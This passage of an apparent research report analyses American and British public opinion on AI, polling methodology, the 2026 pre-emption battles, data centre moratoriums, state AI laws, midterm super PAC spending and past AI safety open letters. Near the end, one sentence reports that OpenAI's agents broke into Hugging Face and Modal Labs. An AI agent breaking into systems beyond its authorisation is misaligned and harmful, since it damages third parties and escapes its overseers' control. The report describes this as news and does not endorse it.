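| Labow | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8% |
| The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October; 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | Bad 57%, good 42% |

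Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of Americans' views on AI and finds more negative answers than positive ones in all of them. The positive share was 9 per cent in one survey and 42 per cent in another, mostly because some pollsters offered a middle answer, which many people chose.

Many people who worry about AI also use it. In NBC's poll, 56 per cent had used a chatbot or similar tool in the past two or three months, and in the October poll half said AI was good for them personally. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

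Independent pollsters have also found strong support for human control. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent of adults thought AI companies were promoting AI to give themselves more power, but 71 per cent also thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

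Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with a median of 34 per cent across the 25 countries and 16 per cent in South Korea (Jungco, 2025, *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows*). In Britain, a survey of about 3,500 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024 found that 72 per cent would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62 per cent two years earlier.

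### The Declaration's survey: 83 per cent or 80?

The Future of Life Institute had the polling firm Tavern Research test the Declaration's principles on 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. The press release, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), reports 83 per cent support for the most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI. But Nguyen reports 80 per cent for the most popular principle and 69 per cent for the least popular.

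The figures in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) differ because they come from different questions. Voters rated each principle on a five-point scale, and 83 per cent agreed that humanity must remain in control, 67 per cent strongly and 16 per cent somewhat. They also chose between two short paragraphs, one describing a future with human control, privacy, protection for children and accountable companies, and the other describing fast progress with light regulation. Eighty per cent chose the first and 10 per cent the second. In five narrower choices of the same kind, the lowest support was 69 per cent, for preventing monopolies and sharing AI's benefits.

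The release is still wrong to call 83 per cent the highest level of agreement, because the principle that people should have the authority and capacity to understand, guide, limit and override AI scored 85. The institute seems to have taken its ranking from another exercise, in which voters saw two principles and picked the one they supported more. Voters chose human control in 70 per cent of its pairings and protecting children from emotional exploitation in 69 per cent.

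Tavern asked voters twice, in identical words, about the principle that companies must represent their systems honestly. The repetition accidentally tested the survey's reliability. Agreement was 83 per cent the first time and 76 per cent after voters had rated more than 20 further statements, while strong disagreement rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. Some people were probably tired or clicking carelessly by then, so gaps of a few points between principles mean very little.

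Tavern recruited voters through web panels, whereas Roser includes only surveys that choose people at random. Panels that anyone can join can give very inaccurate results. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3 per cent in a random sample. AP-NORC also samples at random, and its result of about eight in ten makes the Declaration's figure on human control much more credible.

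### Why agreement can mislead

Some of the principles are hard to reject. In the Declaration's survey, 71 per cent agreed that AI development should prioritise "solving real problems and creating authentic value", but few people would want it to prioritise anything else. Legislators learn more from questions that ask people to accept a trade-off.

Two questions about human control in the same survey allow a rough comparison. When asked only whether humanity must remain in control of AI, 83 per cent of respondents agreed. When asked to choose between a similar statement and the claim that mandatory oversight and hard control rules "slow progress and block useful systems", 77 per cent chose human control and 11 per cent chose the opposing claim.

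A six-point fall is small, and support on the monopolies question was 69 per cent with or without a stated drawback. That is some evidence that support for human control can withstand an opposing argument. But the drawback was abstract, and the institute wrote both sides of the argument. Voters might answer differently if human review meant more expensive insurance or a longer wait for test results.

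In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) came closer to posing a personal trade-off when it asked who should read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Eighty-one per cent still wanted both, 14 per cent wanted only a human and 3 per cent wanted only AI. The question didn't mention what the human's time would cost, so respondents could choose both without giving anything up.

Campaign groups also write questions that make agreement easier. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave blackmail and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as examples. Sixty-three per cent answered yes. The examples bring the danger to mind, and because the question says "could", people only had to think the danger possible to answer yes.

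Mentioning children has a similar effect. A memo by Public Citizen (2026) reports that nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation, while 81 per cent agreed that Congress should not ban state laws that protect children's safety and privacy online. Both results may be accurate, but a senator who saw only the second would overestimate opposition to a general moratorium by about 20 points.

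Question wording affects poll results most on extinction. In September Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, according to Roser. A month later only 33 per cent told Ipsos that there was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. These answers are compatible, because people can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen, as buyers of fire insurance are about fire. Campaigners who cite the 73 per cent as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe are misusing it.

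People can agree with a policy but care much more about something else. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll that asked directly about AI, in which 77 per cent called federal action on it extremely or very urgent. When NBC asked for the most important issue facing the country, 48 per cent put inflation and the cost of living first or second, and 21 per cent named health insurance premiums. NBC's list did not include AI, and only 1 per cent volunteered any issue outside the list. People tend to choose from the options offered, so this probably understates concern about AI, but it gives no sign that AI was among voters' top priorities in March.

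### Which messages move people

The contests between pairs of principles show which parts of the Declaration voters like best.

| Principle | Share of contests won |
|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control | 70% |
| No emotional exploitation of children | 69% |
| Powerful systems must have an off-switch | 60% |
| Criminal penalties for executives | 60% |
| Conditional ban on superintelligence | 43% |
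| No monopolies | 33% |
| Shared prosperity | 33% |
| No undue company influence over rules | 33% |
| Democratic support for major changes | 30% |

The four least popular principles all concern who holds power or wealth. The reliability of the ranking depends on how many pairs each voter judged. If each judged only one, about 60 people saw each principle, and the margin of error would be roughly 13 points. Even then, the gap between 70 and 33 is too large to be chance.

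This is awkward for populists, who consider concentrated power the main problem. Voters don't seem to doubt that diagnosis, since 84 per cent in NBC's March poll agreed that the very rich and powerful are above the law and look out for each other. The Declaration's phrasing may partly explain the result, because a sentence about monopolies that "imperil entrepreneurship" is much less vivid than one about companies exploiting children. People may also find it easier to imagine a rule that protects a child than one that spreads power.

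Extinction also ranks low when polls list several worries about AI. In the October Ipsos poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54 per cent that it would increase inequality. Extinction came last at 33 per cent. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, also found that the public ranked existential risk lowest, below job losses and damage to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

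But rankings show what people already think, and a message can matter most where more people could still change their minds. If three-quarters of voters already want to protect children from chatbots, another advertisement about children may persuade few people. To measure persuasion, researchers have to show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers afterwards.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe did not distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a favorable analysis later. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. All of them then rated how much various dangers worried them. Throughout, participants were much more worried about present harms,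 such as bias and misinformation, than about catastrophic risks.

A union that campaigns on jobs therefore has little reason to fear that a PauseAI leaflet will make its audience stop caring about jobs. The experiments are weaker evidence about a long campaign, because participants read a few headlines and answered immediately. Hoes and Gilardi also measured worry, and it is much easier to make people worry than to get them to call a senator. They didn't compare messages about jobs, children and corporate power, so the rankings are still the best evidence on those.

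### How partisan, how strong and how stable

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans on nearly every question.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose a local data centre (Gallup, March) | 75% | 63% |
| Fear a job loss in the household (Reuters, June) | 61% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June, in Roser) | 56% | 49% |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow, September) | 76% | 54% |
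| AI is bad for society (The Pulse of NH, October) | 63% | 47% |
| High risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, October) | 40% | 24% |

The gap is wider still in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The party gaps are larger in the autumn polls than in the spring and summer polls, and Trump's "HOAX" post of 14 September came between them. The post may have changed some Republicans' views, but the pollsters asked different questions, so comparing the polls can't show that it did.

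Democrats and Republicans differ less on human control. Similar shares of each told AP-NORC that human control should be a priority. In the Declaration's survey, 89 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 per cent of Trump's chose the pro-human paragraph, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026).

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats as recently as 2023. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that the share of Republicans more concerned than excited had fallen by nine points since then, to about half, while the Democratic share had risen from 46 to 51 per cent. Joe Biden was president in 2023 and Trump is now, so part of the worry may reflect distrust of whoever is in charge. If so, a Democratic president could reverse the pattern again. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party on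 AI, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more.

Opinion is strongest about data centres. Forty-eight per cent of Gallup's respondents strongly opposed one in their area, compared with 34 per cent who strongly opposed a nuclear power station. Opinion about AI in general is milder. In the October poll, only 17 per cent thought it extremely bad for society, and 2 per cent thought it extremely good.

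Pew found that the share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52 per cent the following summer. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, partly because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Adults under 30 have become more worried, and 55 per cent of them are now more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group (Pew Research Center, 2026).

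Opinions on narrower questions are changing faster. Pew found that the share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. Semafor reports that in polling by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to nearly 40 per cent in a year, after two years of improving attitudes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months.

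That rise is probably real, because Annenberg surveyed the public both times. But Annenberg's 49 per cent and Gallup's 71 per cent date from roughly the same weeks, and the gap between them is larger than the rise Annenberg measured. Gallup interviewed people by telephone and offered no neutral answer, which probably pushed some undecided people into opposition.

Sixty-nine per cent agreed with the conditional ban on superintelligence and 9 per cent disagreed, but 24 per cent were unsure, compared with 14 per cent on human control. About as many were unsure about monopolies, shared prosperity and democratic support for major changes as about the ban, so campaigners on either side could still win over many voters on all four issues.

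## Elections and legislation

Public support for human control over AI has led to more state and local laws than federal ones. Congress has passed none of the movement's main bills, but it has refused several times to stop states from making their own rules, which is the most important national result the movement has helped achieve.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal pre-emption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, tried to use Trump's budget bill to keep states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. States that kept enforcing them would have lost federal funding, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025).

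Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported the ban. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions, child-safety groups and Steve Bannon opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had the most influence on the outcome. Her state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. She agreed to a five-year compromise with Cruz, abandoned it, and then moved to delete the whole provision, which the Senate did by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to delete it after they had lost the argument.

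Republican leaders and the White House have kept trying.

| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | House Republicans seek to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatens the broadband money of states with "onerous" ones | In force, but it can't repeal a state law |
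| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
| Spring 2026 | Republicans plan to attach pre-emption to bills on children's online safety | No law |
| 4 June 2026 | Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, propose a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI | They introduced a narrower bill in July |
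| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal law overrides state laws such as Colorado's where they conflict | Still a proposal |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes to let stricter state laws survive | No full text yet |

Combining pre-emption with the children's bills was shrewd, because lawmakers who opposed pre-emption would also have had to vote against protecting children. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that the sponsors hoped the package would attract both parties.

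The industry's complaint about state AI laws is reasonable. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's president, Matt Schruers, told a Washington panel on 1 December that some states make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. The association's estimate that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is much less persuasive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

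Federal proposals to override state AI laws have narrowed considerably. Cruz wanted to suspend nearly every state AI law for a decade. By March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), the White House was willing to let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection and let local authorities decide where data centres go, but it still wanted to stop states from regulating AI development. This would keep the rules voters feel most strongly about but remove those that matter most to people worried about superintelligence.

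### Pressure without a statute

The administration has influenced state laws without Congress. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have let people appeal automated decisions on jobs, loans and housing, with human review where feasible. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with one that relies mainly on notice, and the governor, Jared Polis, signed it on 14 May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may only have hastened the change, because Polis had doubts about the original act when he signed it and the state had already delayed it.

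The administration intervened earlier in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia told the December panel that he would bring it back.

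The administration's position has changed several times. In early May, after Anthropic previewed a model called Mythos that raised fears about cyberattacks, officials considered requiring government clearance before companies released some advanced models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to drug approval, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Max Tegmark had been making the same comparison. In September Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax, in October he announced a task force on superintelligence under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and in November he said he didn't mind guardrails. Hassett made his remarks after the Mythos preview, so the companies' own products may have influenced the administration at least as much as the movement did.

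### The bills in Congress

| Bill | What it would do | Which demand it takes up |
|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, March 2026) | Halt construction until Congress protects workers, consumers and the environment | The local opponents' demand, which the Declaration omits |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | Share AI companies' wealth through a public fund | Shared prosperity, in a form the Declaration avoids |
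| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, July 2026) | Set federal rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Independent review and honesty about capabilities |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar, September 2026) | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist | The ban on superintelligence, without the Declaration's conditions for lifting it |

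The superintelligence bill goes further than the Declaration because it would ban superintelligence permanently, though its pause on other advanced AI would be temporary. According to the sponsors' announcement on Common Dreams, the bill would also immediately halt AI that can develop biochemical weapons or that develops new AI "instead of humans". Developers already use AI for much of their research, so the rule on AI that develops new AI would affect current work long before anyone came close to superintelligence.

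The Obernolte–Trahan bill started as a 269-page draft with a much milder approach. It covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It classed a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion, for example through a cyberattack. Licensed auditors would have inspected the companies every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These duties are specific enough for a court to enforce, unlike most of the Declaration's principles. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, later said, "Three years is a lifetime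 in AI".

The July version, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a measure of computing power. It would have stopped states from adding duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report a dangerous incident and California gave them three, the July wording would override California's deadline, while the revision would keep it. Judges would have to decide harder cases, such as whether a state law that required fewer audits but made the results public was more protective.

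The revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sanders and Casar would stop that practice, whereas Trahan would let it continue under inspection.

On 29 October, progressives in the House introduced a smaller proposal, a resolution against any bailout of AI companies if the boom collapses. Bannon also opposes a bailout. The resolution can't bind a future Congress, though it can make approving a bailout embarrassing.

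All of these proposals expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again.

### Data centre moratoriums in the states

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in April 2026. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because of one project in Jay, a town of fewer than 5,000 people that lost more than 100 jobs when a mill closed in 2023. The developers planned to spend $550 million there and expected to create 800 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones, according to Straight Arrow's *Data centers are a thorny issue for Democrats. Maine shows us why*. Mills dropped out of the Democratic primary for the US Senate four days after the veto, but probably not because of it, since she was already far behind.

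In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order imposing a moratorium of up to a year on new environmental permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, while officials write common standards. The legislature had passed a bill covering sites above 20 megawatts, but it had not reached her desk, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Her order also directs officials to give unions a say in hiring and wages and to help towns negotiate payments from developers. Towns that don't want a data centre at all may see the payments as an attempt to buy their consent. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) calls the result a convoluted regulatory regime.

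The pause in Texas matters more, because the state was on course to become the world's largest data centre market. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, predicted in November 2025 that Texas would be the centre of AI development. On 3 August 2026 he stopped new grid connections for data centres needing at least 75 megawatts, and on 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits of every size. State agencies are auditing how more than 400 data centres use power, water and tax breaks. Analysts at BloombergNEF estimated that the first pause put nearly 50 gigawatts of planned capacity at risk, about a fifth of the national total, according to Infobae's *Texas bloquea todos los permisos para centros de datos* (2026). The audit should finish in December, so the pause could be short.

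Governors imposed both pauses, and both end when officials finish their work. The pauses restrain the industry's growth but give nobody more authority over the AI that runs inside the data centers.

### Chatbots, laboratories and work

Bills to protect children have had more success than most AI legislation. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. It also lets injured users sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children. Texas now forbids developing AI that encourages suicide or self-harm, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

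California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, both require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws help outsiders see what the companies are doing but don't give officials the power to shut down an AI system.

Rules on human oversight at work have made the least progress of the three. Newsom vetoed the union-backed SB 7, and Colorado replaced its act before the right to appeal took effect. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that discriminates and required them to tell workers when they use AI, but this falls well short of a right to human review. Connecticut passed a broader law in May 2026 with safeguards for AI in employment, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it although the computer industry's trade association had asked him to veto it.

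### Super PACs

Leading the Future, the super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, copied the cryptocurrency industry's methods from 2024. It planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who wanted a single, light set of national AI rules. Its advertisements discussed subjects like immigration and the economy, often without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A win by one of its candidates was therefore very weak evidence of what voters thought about AI regulation.

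NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a Bloomberg report, gives the results for both sides.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races then uncalled | 10 of 17 |
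| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's success rate is much higher, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. According to an Intercept analysis summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections.

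Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June and blamed AI "oligarchs". The industry had made him its first major target, but the group supporting him spent nearly twice as much, so money alone is a poor explanation for his defeat. Other legislators might still take his loss as a warning, because few could count on $15 million in help.

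The victory hurt Leading the Future in other ways. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The group also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then backed the kind of state regulation its donors oppose. In South Carolina, an allied super PAC spent $4.8 million in the last weeks of the campaign trying to keep the Republican senator Darline Graham in office, but she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

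### What AI decided in 2026

The clearest case is that of Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah state Senate, who chaired the authority that approved the Stratos data centre project in Box Elder County. He lost the Republican primary on 23 June to the attorney Stephanie Hollist, with 35 per cent of the vote to her 43 and a third candidate's 22, on the election-night count in FOX 13 News' *Utah's State Senate president concedes in Republican Primary race*. KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) reports that Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, said the race would almost certainly have been uncompetitive without Stratos.

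Two of Box Elder's three county commissioners lost the same day. One of them, Lee Perry, said he lost his seat because he voted for Stratos. But Nathan Tueller, who beat him, had decided to run before the controversy and thought the commission was right to approve it, according to UPR's *Box Elder data center campus claims two casualties* (2026).

Fiefia won his state Senate primary that day by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Cann attributed the win mainly to Fiefia's popularity and energy, and also mentioned voters who disliked his opponent's part in redesigning the state flag. Fiefia's stand against the White House on AI does not seem to have been the main reason he won.

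In November voters took the restrictive side on 40 of 41 local measures on data centres (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026), though other outlets count a few more measures. All 18 Ohio communities that voted chose limits, and voters in Piqua also recalled three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project (WOWO, *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, 2026). Majorities of around 80 per cent in several Ohio towns must have included many Republicans.

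These votes were only about data centres, so they are the best evidence that the movement's supporters can win. They will change less than the margins suggest, because many measures apply only above 25 megawatts or for a limited time, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) expects existing sites to become more valuable as new ones become harder to build. A town that wanted to restrain the largest companies may therefore have helped those that had already built there.

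The national result is much harder to attribute to AI. Democrats won 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 in the House. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked what drove people's votes, only 1 per cent chose AI. Both results can be true, because an issue can matter to voters without being the main reason for their vote. *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026), published by the conservative commentary site Hot Air, cites exit polls in which 74 per cent called the war in Iran a crucial or major factor. Petrol was also more expensive than on any previous American election day.

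The Texas governor's race calls for the same caution. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Abbott, but he had already stopped permits for them. Voters who cared only about stopping data centres had little reason to prefer her unless they doubted his commitment. Data centres probably added to the Democrats' victory there, but the Republicans would have done badly anyway, with an unpopular president, a costly war and expensive fuel.

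### Britain

Britain had no comparable breakthrough, although the public there also wants regulation. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but ministers postponed the bill after taking office. The government's AI Security Institute began testing advanced models but had no legal power to stop their release. In 2025 the House of Lords, supported by musicians such as Elton John, voted repeatedly to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove the requirement each time.

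English towns can't ban data centres by ballot, and ministers can overrule a council that refuses one. In 2025 Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, approved a data centre at Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire that the local council had rejected.

Ministers have moved faster on sexual images. After people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children, ministers promised in January 2026 to bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent. A British government that wanted wider rules could also pass them in months, because no president could veto them and no state could sue. American campaigners can win in many more places, but almost no single victory would settle the question.

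### Which demands became law

The demands that have succeeded are ones a single legislature could meet at modest cost to the industry. A town can refuse a data center, and a state can require chatbot makers to protect children or laboratories to publish safety plans. Idaho and Utah denied AI legal personhood at little cost to any company. Legislators can also hear testimony from parents of people harmed by chatbots, while nobody can yet testify about harm from superintelligence.

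If California banned superintelligence, a company could train its models in another state, so a ban needs Congress and probably other governments. A ban would also stop companies from building what they most want to build. A public fund, human review at work and rules against monopolies threaten profits too. Voters in the Declaration's survey ranked the principles on wealth and monopoly near the bottom.

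Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will have 56, so they will need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat votes in favor. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and, with everyone voting, 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

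These rules helped the movement block pre-emption, but they will also help the industry block almost everything else. The most plausible national law is therefore a trade, in which companies accept audits and incident reports in exchange for a single set of rules. Trahan's floor would keep the audits and let states add to them. That is better for people who want more human control, but it gives companies little reason to agree. Obernolte has not yet accepted the floor.

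## How expert-led AI safety advocacy compares

AI safety specialists promoted audits and incident reports, the main duties in the Obernolte–Trahan bill, for years before Sanders or Bannon took an interest in AI. These researchers, think tanks and funders mostly tried to persuade company leaders and officials directly. The journalist Alys Key called this "an inside game", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. The specialists' public letters and statements show how much this approach achieved and why some of them sought allies.

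### The principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited leaders from universities and industry to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. The US government, which paid for much of their research, soon made similar precautions a condition of funding.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed participants before the 2017 Asilomar meeting, asked small groups to revise the draft principles, and kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported, according to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the 23 that met this threshold. Nguyen names Sam Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis among the signatories and endorsers.

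Two of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles are that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and that everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates. The Pro-Human AI Declaration includes both in similar words. But the people building AI made these promises themselves in 2017, while the coalition demanding them in 2026 had excluded the industry from its discussions.

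California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 2018. The fifth principle asked developers to cooperate so that none of them cut corners on safety, but Altman, Musk and Hassabis spent the following years racing one another. The biologists' agreement had worked largely because the government controlled their research funding. Private investors paid for most of the AI race and did not require developers to follow the principles.

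### Two statements in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the institute published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it, including Musk. No leading laboratory agreed to stop, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to slow AI down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argues that a pause "made little sense back then". He writes that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair objection to spending six months on research. But the signatories also wanted governments to use the time to build oversight,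 and Congress could have started on that without a better model to study.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton. Signing was easy because the statement didn't ask them to do anything, but it helped make a fringe worry respectable. That November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, accepted that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up what became its AI Security Institute. The institute is probably the best result of insider advocacy, although it can't block a release.

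### Superintelligence and the employees' letter

The Future of Life Institute sought signatures for its October 2025 superintelligence statement far beyond the AI laboratories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Bannon and Beck. More than 106,000 people have now signed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed the sentence on extinction, but they did not sign this call for a prohibition.

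The institute sometimes overstated its case. Its poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the status quo. In the press release by Hardin, Max Tegmark described this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not choose the status quo, including the undecided, as an opponent of the race. No government adopted the prohibition, but the organisers put it into the Declaration five months later.

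On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading laboratories published the next important text, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

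The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagree with one another. It is easier for people who disagree to sign the same request when it asks only for the means to slow down.

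Employees were asking politicians to act, but in September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws told the laboratories to work together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated action to slow development was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

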